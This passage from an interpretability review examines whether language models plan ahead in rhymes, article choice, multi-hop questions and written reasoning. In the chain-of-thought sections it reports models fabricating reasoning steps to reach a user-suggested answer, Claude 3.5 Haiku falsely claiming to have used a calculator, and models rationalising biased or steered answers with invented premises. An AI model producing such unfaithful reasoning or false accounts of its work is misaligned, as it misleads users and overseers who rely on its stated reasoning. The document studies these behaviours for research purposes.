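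Nainani and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B chose its rhyme word even later. Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both of their criteria for planning at any step. Features that favoured "habit" influenced the output only at the final token, so changing them did not alter the earlier words. The other relevant features responded to fragments of sound, such as "et", or to compulsion, as in "must" and "had to grab". The researchers infer that sound and theme combined at the end to select "habit". "Crunchy habit" fits this account, since "crunchy" suits a snack better than a habit.

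The result comes from one couplet. The method could also miss a feature that represents a sound and influenced "tasty" or "crunchy" without strongly favouring "habit". Nainani and colleagues examined only MLP outputs, and they applied tools trained on the text-only version of the model to the version trained to follow instructions.

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of short-range lookahead in a small minority of Qwen3 couplets, where a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They strengthened this and similar features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. A sentence that had begun "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". The words "in the" prepare for "night", but only two words in advance. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the steered continuations were coherent, contained the intended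 word and had adapted their wording to it. The effect was also sensitive to steering strength.

### Do the earlier words lead up to the rhyme?

In the regeneration test, Maar and colleagues have a model complete its own second line without the first line or the original last word. This test gives stronger evidence of planning than steering at the rhyme word does, because the prompt no longer contains the rhyme word, so any preference for the original sound has to come from the remaining words.

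Comparing the result with the average rate for the other rhyme families allows for some sounds being more common than others. For example, suppose 20% of new endings belong to the "-ight" family and 2% to the "-oat" family, whatever the first line was. Averaged over equal numbers of lines from the two families, the rate is (20 + 2)/2 = 11% for both the original sound and the other sound, so the test correctly finds no effect. In the experiment, every model scored above chance.

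Steering gave a similar result. When Maar and colleagues steered a model towards a new rhyme sound, the resulting lines led to that sound about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs. The first line was unchanged, so its subject cannot explain why the new wording favoured the new sound. The steering vector might still have encoded a subject as well as a sound. The researchers balanced the training lines for some rhyme families to keep any single word from dominating a vector, but this does not remove themes that the whole family shares.

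Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with a related test. For each couplet, they had the model write the second line twice, once normally and once while steering it towards a new rhyme. They then removed the last word of each line and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often for both lines, so the steered wording had not made it more likely. Without steering, the model completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even though their wording was supposed to lead to the new one.

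The difference between the tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could look back and find a rhyme however badly the second line had prepared for it, which could hide a small effect of the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so that wording was the only source of information about the rhyme. Their test can detect a weak tendency, and Qwen3 models were among those that scored above chance. Together, the results suggest that the earlier words of the second line do favour the rhyme slightly in these models, but that the models depend much more on looking back.

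In the larger Qwen3 models, the steering changed more than the final word. Hanna and Ameisen compared how long each new line stayed identical to the original. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the steered lines diverged earlier than lines that differed only because of random sampling, but in the two smallest models they did not. However, the completion test suggests that the lines mostly changed without becoming better suited to their rhymes.

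### Lookahead or a tilt towards certain words

A model could score above chance in the regeneration test without representing a particular ending. The sound at the end of the first line might make certain words more likely throughout the second line, because those words often occur in lines that rhyme on that sound. This would be constraint satisfaction, with the model using the earlier sound at every step to favour the associated words.

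An example from Gemma 2 9B shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model began the next line "And stood for years, enduring" and favoured ending it with "every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards the sound of "pain", it favoured "sun and rain". The word "sun" doesn't have that sound, but it leads naturally to "rain".

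The model may have represented "rain" as the ending and chosen "sun" to lead up to it. Or it may have learned that "sun" often appears in lines that rhyme with "pain", and chosen "rain" only after writing "sun and". The regeneration test would succeed in either case, because "enduring sun and" suggests "rain" to any reader.

Maar and colleagues traced how the sound affects these choices. Two attention heads attend to the rhyme word and the line break from every position in the second line. The researchers inserted these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one. Across four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. In the "brick" example, it reproduced 89%. Later MLP layers then converted the information into predictions of specific words.

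The heads contribute significantly at only some positions, usually towards the end of the line. This counts against a uniform tilt towards the rhyme sound, but a model could learn to use the sound only where it makes a difference. Maar and colleagues did not test whether "rain" was represented when the model chose "sun". They report examples in which a model produced a suitable rhyming word before the line would naturally end. A general push towards the sound would produce this error more readily than a plan for the last word of the line.

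Researchers could test the influence of subject matter by running the regeneration test on pairs of first lines like Ma and Rui's, whose rhyme words have similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear." If the second lines still led to different rhymes after the first lines were removed, a shared theme would be an unlikely explanation. Ma and Rui's experiment cannot show this because their prompts supplied the opening words of the second line and they scored only the final rhyme.

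The sound could still be causing the tilt. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to change the planned word but keep the sound, for instance by replacing a representation of "rain" with one of "pain" before the model writes "sun". "Sun" should remain just as likely if the sound alone determines the wording, but should give way to a word that leads to "pain" if the model chooses its words to reach a particular ending. Changing "rabbit" to "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a test of this kind, and the wording changed along with the ending. The closest equivalent in open models is the attempt to steer between "night" and "light", which measured only the last word. Repeating it in Gemma 3 27B and comparing the words before the ending would test lookahead more directly than any couplet experiment on open models so far.

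## Is choosing "a" or "an" a case of looking ahead?

Sometimes it is. The clearest evidence is a model that represents a noun such as "accountant" before writing it and uses that representation to choose "an". But the noun is only one word away, and the same model is much worse at preparing for a rhyme.

The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" doesn't contain "accountant" or its opening sound, so a model that writes "an" has no visible word to agree with. In a couplet, the word to rhyme with is already in the text. The model could still have learned to associate the description directly with "an", so to test whether it looked ahead, an experimenter has to find a representation of the noun and change it.

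"An" is more informative than "a", because a model that always writes "a" will usually be right. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, an early investigation, found it surprisingly hard to write a prompt for which GPT-2's top prediction was "an". It also identified one MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting "an". That neuron belongs to the last part of the process, though, and what activates it is an open question.

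### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on three tasks in which a short word has to agree with a later one.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458, of which 105 need "an" |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 |
| el/la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo ("the octopus") | 411, of which 188 need "la" |

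All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an". Accuracy on the "an" prompts was higher at 4 billion parameters, rose again at 8 billion, and passed 80% at 14 billion. On the verb task, models with at least 8 billion parameters always wrote "is" where it was correct, while smaller ones mostly failed to.

The small models had trouble with "is" because they did not use the number to choose the verb, even though they could do the arithmetic. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

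### Removing and boosting the noun

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the features for "accountant" activated other features that raise the probability of "an". To test this pathway on many prompts, Hanna and Ameisen automatically selected features that were active at the last word of the prompt and linked to the expected noun. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

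Removing the features lowered the probability of "an", and boosting them raised it sharply. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Boosting the noun features worked even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Their failures therefore seem to come at least partly from not activating the noun features strongly enough in advance.

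Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that need "a". We would expect this from lookahead if "a" is the default, because a model that loses its representation of "therapist" would still choose "a". But then the experiment can't show whether the noun influences the choice of "a". Replacing "therapist" with "accountant" inside the network would be a better test.

### Could something simpler explain the effect?

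Direct-effects interventions by Hanna and Ameisen imply that most of the noun features' effect on "an" passes through other features, such as those for "say 'an'". The noun features could also raise "an" directly, because a network scores each possible token by comparing its final hidden state with a vector for that token, and the direction for "accountant" could happen to overlap with the vector for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features but held all the other features at their normal values. Removing the noun features then did less harm than when the other features could change, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped.

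This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the features represent the coming noun. Hanna and Ameisen note that these features seem to represent the word in general, whether or not the model is about to write it. A feature for the subject of accounting could also activate "say 'an'" through a learned association. Swapping "accountant" for "bookkeeper" would help settle this, because the subject would stay almost the same while the article changed from "an" to "a".

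Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Many long words take several tokens, and few people would say that a model plans the last one when it writes the first. Hanna and Ameisen reply that "is 1 dog left" is not a plausible unit, and that features for the number 1 affect the choice of "is" in much the same way. Their reply is somewhat persuasive because the model has to do a subtraction before it can choose the verb. However, the model might choose "is" by computing only that the answer is singular, without using a representation of "1".

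The single-unit account is compatible with lookahead as defined here, because a representation of the later word would still determine the current one. But the lookahead would be much more modest, closer to finishing a word than to planning a sentence. A result from Hanna and Ameisen counts against the account. When they used the noun features to steer unrelated stories, the models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, whereas a feature for the whole phrase should have produced both.

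The Spanish results were much weaker. No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and changing the noun features had little effect because there were few to change. Those few responded to the English noun, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 is weaker in Spanish. The models still got some articles right, so either the transcoders missed the relevant features or the models used other clues. In the octopus example, for instance, copying the article from the start of the sentence would give the right answer.

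Results were better in Chinese, though the test used only ten sentences. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "one loaf of bread", and the noun determines which measure word is correct. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the noun features in one sentence with those from another. The measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Direct-effects interventions were about half as effective, so the noun features' direct effect explains more here than in English.

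### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues changed the expected noun without using features. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. For each pair, they built a steering vector from these questions, as they had from first lines in the rhyme experiments, and added it near the end of a new question.

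In all 23 models, steering towards a noun also made the matching article more likely. When the question strongly suggested the original noun, however, the new noun appeared far less often than it did in answers to questions that called for it. Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several positions and layers, so changing one of them only partly replaces it.

They count the change of article as backward planning. This evidence is stronger than the evidence from steering at a rhyme word, because the prompt contains no word that fixes the article. But the steering vector comes from questions about elephants and whales, so it may change what the question seems to be about. The model could then derive the article and the noun separately from the altered question. The experiment shows that both depend on the same earlier information, but not that the article depends on a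 representation of the noun.

A smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B shows how the two can occur separately. Maar and colleagues asked the model questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and began its answer with "Now there". They then steered the model between the answers 1 and 3.

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
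| 1 | "are 3" | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |

In the first row, the verb often changed but the number never did, which suggests that the model can choose "are" without representing "3" as its answer. The second row supports lookahead more. On the question about keys, steering produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never continued with "1", so the new verb alone does not explain the new number. They call this suggestive evidence, which seems right for a test with so few questions.

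### Does the noun's sound determine the article?

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for a representation of the noun's first sound, which determines the choice between "a" and "an". They found a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. This direction also correctly classified nearly all the words with misleading spellings, such as "hour" and "university".

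Kim and Lee then trained a linear map to predict the noun from the hidden state just before the article. In the late layers, the correct noun was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. By running the map in reverse, they found the direction in that state that corresponds to the noun's first sound. Changing the state along this direction switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and in 86% of cases in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Similar interventions switched the article in 75% of French cases and 66% of Italian ones.

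The map shows that the hidden state contains information about the particular noun. The steering result is harder to interpret, because by the late layers the state also contains the model's choice of article. If the model is about to write "an", the next word almost certainly begins with a vowel sound, so the map could learn to predict the sound from the article. Running the map in reverse would recover a direction for "an" itself. The steering worked only in the last layers, where this explanation is most plausible. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they rely on an auxiliary probe and have not identified the exact computation.

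Kim and Lee's smallest model has 1 billion parameters, whereas Qwen3 models of about that size never chose "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's task. The findings are compatible because Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia passages where the model had already predicted both the article and the next word correctly. They studied how models succeed, while Hanna and Ameisen also measured how often. The improvement between 4 and 14 billion parameters is therefore specific to Qwen3 and Hanna and Ameisen's prompts, and doesn't establish a minimum size for lookahead.

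### Planning and improvising in code

Computer code offers a similar test, since a comma or bracket may make sense only if a particular expression follows. Nainani and colleagues applied their definitions of planning and improvisation to Gemma-2-2B on short Python problems. Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so their procedure narrows the search:

1. Find a small set of features that largely accounts for the model's next token.
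2. Keep those that favour a token appearing later in the output, and group them by that token, layer and position.
3. Steer against each group as a whole and apply the test for planning.
4. For groups that pass, work backwards to find the earliest position where the effect occurs.
5. Test the remaining features for improvisation.

In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second value. It had written `sorted(marks` and was about to add `, key=lambda x: x[1]`. Python counts from zero, so the "1" selects the second value. A feature favouring "1" was already active at "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket without specifying which value to sort by.

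This meets their definition of planning, but constraint satisfaction could explain it too. The instructions are to sort by "the second value", and the feature for "1" may only encode that requirement. Suppressing the feature would then stop part of the instructions from affecting the output. The rule that excludes goals already in the prompt doesn't exclude this case, because the prompt expresses the goal in different words.

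The paper is inconsistent about another example, in which the model wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers. According to the main text, the model was planning for a "2", but the appendix lists the suppressed token as "1", which was already in the prompt and should have made the case unclassifiable. This may be a typo.

The procedure classified 24 of 60 problems, all of which the instruction-tuned model had solved. It found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and no clear rule separated the two groups. The text-only version of the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It sometimes planned badly. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the correct one.

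Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. Their examples support the claim that tuning does not create planning, since the text-only model also met their definition of it. The evidence for refinement is weaker because it rests on six failures, and the planning problems may just have been harder. Tuning had mixed effects in Qwen3, where Hanna and Ameisen found that the text-only models were slightly better at choosing "an" and the tuned models were much better at choosing "is".

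### From one word to a whole line

The experiments on "a" and "an" show that next-token training can produce lookahead, at least over one word. They provide little evidence about whether a model plans a whole line. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that used "accountant" to choose "an" showed little sign of writing its couplets to lead up to their rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning is common and useful for prediction. Similarly, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to answering questions.

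The article task is also unusually easy, because the description nearly determines the noun, there are only two articles to choose from, and the noun follows almost at once. To plan a line, a model has to settle on one of many possible endings and let it influence several words. Planning an argument is harder still, because the conclusion may be hundreds of tokens away and the text written before it can change what it should be. Evidence of planning at that distance has to come from experiments on longer outputs.

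## Does multi-step question answering involve looking ahead?

When a model answers a multi-step question immediately, the intermediate steps happen inside the network and the answer is the next word, so the model has no later word to prepare for. When it writes out its reasoning first, it could reach an answer before it starts to explain it, and that answer could influence the explanation. This would be lookahead over a much longer distance than choosing an article to fit the noun after it. Recent studies find that models often do have an answer early, at least on easy questions, but the evidence that this answer shapes the explanation is weaker.

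### An unspoken step is not a future word

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but features for naming a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly changed the Texas features.

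They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a version of the prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt it was given still mentioned Dallas. It must therefore have used its representation of the state to find the capital. The network also had a shortcut, in which the Dallas features promoted "Austin" directly.

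This is good evidence that the model combines two facts, a process researchers call composition. It isn't evidence of lookahead, because "Texas" is an intermediate step toward the next word, not a later output, and the model may never write it.

Composition and lookahead can occur together. In the earlier example "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", a model does both if it uses the result of the subtraction to choose "is". Similarly, when a network traces a path back from its goal, the nodes it finds on the way are both intermediate results and later outputs.

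### How reliably models combine two facts

Early evidence for the middle step was mixed. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Each fact the model must retrieve is a "hop". For the first hop, they found that the hidden state at the end of the song title favoured the start of "Stevie Wonder" more strongly than it did with a different song, such as "Thriller", in about 70% of cases. For the second hop, they boosted this preference, and in 60% of cases the model's answer became more like its answer to a direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother.

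Both tests succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. For some types of question, the rate was above 80%. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop happens, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They transplanted hidden states into an unrelated prompt that led the model to describe the entity each state represented. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, John Lennon typically became readable at "Imagine" around layer 8, and Yoko Ono at the last word around layer 17.

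This order suggests why a model can recall each fact separately and still fail to combine them. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that the model had got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the prompt again and inserted the state at an earlier layer, which gave the network more layers to finish the computation. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. However, they counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some repairs may have been luck.

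The order may not hold for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied the same reading method to questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, Llama 3 followed the expected order. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last word around layer 4, slightly before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject of the question. The model may have reached some of these answers by association instead of working through each hop.

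Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed completely to combine two invented facts learned separately through fine-tuning, but had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. However, a model trained on both facts in one document can learn to associate the first entity directly with the answer, without combining the facts.

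Part of the problem seems to be how fine-tuning stores new facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) added facts about fictional people who worked at real places to a Qwen2.5 model, then tested it with questions about those places. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 11% accuracy. A method designed to make the stored fact resemble the model's own representation of the place raised this to 41%. The maximum possible was about 66%, because the model could not always give the fact about the place.

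Even with every fact in the prompt, two-hop reasoning can be slow to emerge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, linked each of them to someone born in the same year, and asked for a birth year that the model could find only by following a link. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

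The strongest commercial models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without written reasoning. In some runs, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

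| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

The much older GPT-4 reached 9.7% on two hops, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so he counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance he missed some hidden reasoning.

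The filler adds positions at which the network can compute, but no layers. Its benefit suggests that running out of layers, the problem Biran and colleagues identified, is not the only limit.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions, though it still does badly on some of the examples. In broader tests, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could correctly answer half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this rate has roughly doubled every year since 2019. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning could also have the answer before it writes any reasoning, which makes lookahead possible.

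### Working back from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a step in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, to fit the final answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4.

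The features behind the "0.8" show that the model had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended on the new one. On a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, whichever answer the user suggested.

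When no answer was suggested, the model's output included a claim that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in that case, although their method could have missed one.

In the hinted case, the model satisfies a constraint by reasoning back from a given result. The user had already supplied the 4, and the 5 was also in the text, so the model only had to find the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. This resembles backward planning, because a number that the model will write later determines one that it writes now, but it needs no representation of anything beyond the existing context.

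A longer calculation could involve lookahead even with a hint. Suppose the model had to add 3 to the cosine before multiplying by 5, and the user suggested 19. The model could work back from 19 to 3.8 and then to 0.8. It would write 0.8 before 3.8, so it would have to compute a later output in advance. If changing the model's representation of 3.8 changed the 0.8 it wrote, the model would be looking ahead.

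Maar and colleagues go further and treat the rationalisation of suggested answers as evidence of implicit planning. They cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which models biased towards wrong answers often wrote explanations justifying those answers. Maar and colleagues argue that the model must represent the suggested answer before it writes the explanation. This is plausible, but when the answer is in the prompt, the model can attend to it while writing each sentence, just as it can attend to a rhyme word earlier in the text.

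Two other results on visible answers also don't require the model to represent an answer it has not yet seen. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies models that are given a question and its answer and have to write the reasoning between them. Instructing them to ignore the answer made the reasoning depend on it more. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used probes on hidden states to distinguish answers that depended on a hint from answers the model would have given anyway. The probes did better than another model that read the written reasoning, so hidden states can show a hint's influence when the written reasoning does not.

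### Answers that the model reaches itself

A better test of lookahead uses questions without hints. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its hidden state just before the reasoning began.

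The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The probe score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
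| Judging sentences about sport | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the model most. Cox and colleagues infer that on this task, models work out the answer while they write.

They also steered the models along the direction the probes had found. This changed the final answer far more often than random changes of the same size, and sometimes it changed the reasoning as well. On a question involving the footballer Lionel Messi, steering towards "plausible" led the model to write that Messi is a basketball player, which supported the new answer. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

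The Messi example does not establish backward planning, even though the model invented a premise that led to the answer. Cox and colleagues applied the steering at every token of the response, including the answer. The vector could therefore have made the model more likely to treat things as plausible as it wrote each sentence, without any answer stored in advance. It could also have changed the final word directly, which would explain the conclusions that did not follow. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and that the probes seem to detect general concepts such as "implausible". Such a concept describes the sentence in the question as well as the coming answer.

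Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report similar results for reasoning models, which receive further training to reason at length before they answer. The models had to decide whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 before the model produced its first word of reasoning. However, some prompts offered no tools, so a probe could do well partly by detecting whether any were available.

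Steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the highest strengths, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the change. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote an argument that setting the volume to 100 was the right response. As in the study by Cox and colleagues, the steering continued while the model wrote, so it could have influenced each sentence separately. A vector for an unrelated decision changed nothing, which at least rules out general disruption as the cause.

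### When the answer forms

An answer can shape only the reasoning that comes after it forms, so a late answer leaves less room for lookahead. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, by using probes and by interrupting the models to ask for an answer. Another model read the same partial reasoning and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet.

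On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes and interruptions revealed the final answer long before the text did. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates. An early answer therefore has less opportunity to influence the reasoning on harder questions.

In arithmetic and some decisions, the answer also appears late. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small Qwen models had the answer to school-level word problems after the first written step in fewer than 5% of cases. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that could act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, probes predicted its decision about as well as a baseline that used only text, with scores between 0.64 and 0.68. The score rose to 0.976 at the end. A probe that late may be reading a decision that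 the reasoning has already stated, so it is weak evidence of what the model had decided beforehand.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the answer often settles abruptly. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and made the model answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the sentence that raised the model's confidence most typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next largest increase. Depending on the model and task, this sentence came between 13% and 68% of the way through the reasoning.

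To check that the later text mattered less, they altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when the changes came after the decisive sentence, but in only 61% when the changes came before that sentence and the later text was absent.

These results show that later reasoning often has little effect on the answer. Lookahead requires the reverse, that an answer the model hasn't written yet affects its reasoning. If the decisive sentence states the answer, everything after it can be constraint satisfaction, because the model can read the answer in its own text. The answers that Boppana and colleagues found before the text revealed them are better candidates for lookahead, but finding such an answer doesn't show that the model used it to choose its next sentence.

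An experimenter could test this with a version of the hinted arithmetic problem that has no hint and that the model can solve before it writes anything. Suppose the model explains 7 × 8 + 6 by writing 56 and then 62. The 56 is not evidence of lookahead, because the model can get it by multiplying 7 by 8. But suppose the experimenter finds a representation of 62 at the end of the question and changes it to 67, without intervening further as the model writes. A model reasoning back from its own answer would write 61 first, because 61 + 6 = 67. A model working forwards would still write 56, though it might end on 67 if it had stored its answer in advance but used it only for the last number.

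## Which experiments can separate the two explanations?

An experiment can separate lookahead from constraint satisfaction only if the two explanations predict different results. They predict different results for the arithmetic test just described, but the same result for patching the rhyme word of a couplet.

The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Result if the network looks ahead | Result if it only satisfies constraints | What else could produce the result |
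|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the line break for the ending | The probe identifies the word better than the rhyme sound and subject allow | The probe does no better than the sound and subject allow | The probe learned the task itself, or the network never uses the information |
| Patch the rhyme word | The rhyme changes | The rhyme changes | Both explanations predict the same result |
| Patch the line break | The ending changes, and the earlier words change to suit it | Nothing changes, or only the sound does | The patch also carries the subject, or a second pathway hides an effect |
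| Steer towards another ending | The earlier words lead up to the new ending | The earlier words do not lead up to it | The vector carries a subject, or is strong enough to disrupt the text |
| Regenerate the ending without the first line | The remaining words favour the original ending | The remaining words favour it no more than chance | The rhyme sound made associated words more likely throughout the line |
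| Train without credit for preparation (myopic training) | Performance falls | Performance hardly falls | The network prepares without looking ahead, or its lookahead also helps the next prediction |
| Set puzzles with dead ends | The network avoids steps that cannot lead to a solution | The network often takes such steps | The network memorised solutions or learned a shortcut |

### Probes that learn the task

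A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned and not what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the probe to predict the labels. The network can't have encoded random labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

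selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high part-of-speech accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

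Accuracy and selectivity can also support different conclusions about where information is. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The same could happen when researchers compare a probe at the line break with one at a later position.

In a couplet experiment, the control task would give each rhyme word a random label, so "fright" might always have label 12. If a probe at the line break learned these labels well, the probe itself could also have learned that couplets with "fright" tend to end on "night".

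A control probe has to be able to use the same shortcut as the real probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state was. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 cases reported for the main layers.

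### Information that the network does not use

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. But a network can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. When they probed one of these networks with new sentences in both tenses, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing.

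Much of the information came from the word vectors, which a model had learned from other text. When the same kind of network started with random vectors instead, its accuracy fell to 61.4%, still above chance.

A similar experiment could test whether a network carries the rhyme sound to the line break in preparation for the second line. An experimenter would train one small network on rhymed couplets and another on the same lines, re-paired so that they do not rhyme. If probes recovered the sound equally well at both networks' line breaks, its presence there would not be evidence of preparation.

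### Findings in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many of its methods also produce plausible findings in networks with random weights. They recommend repeating each analysis on random networks and calculating

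p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

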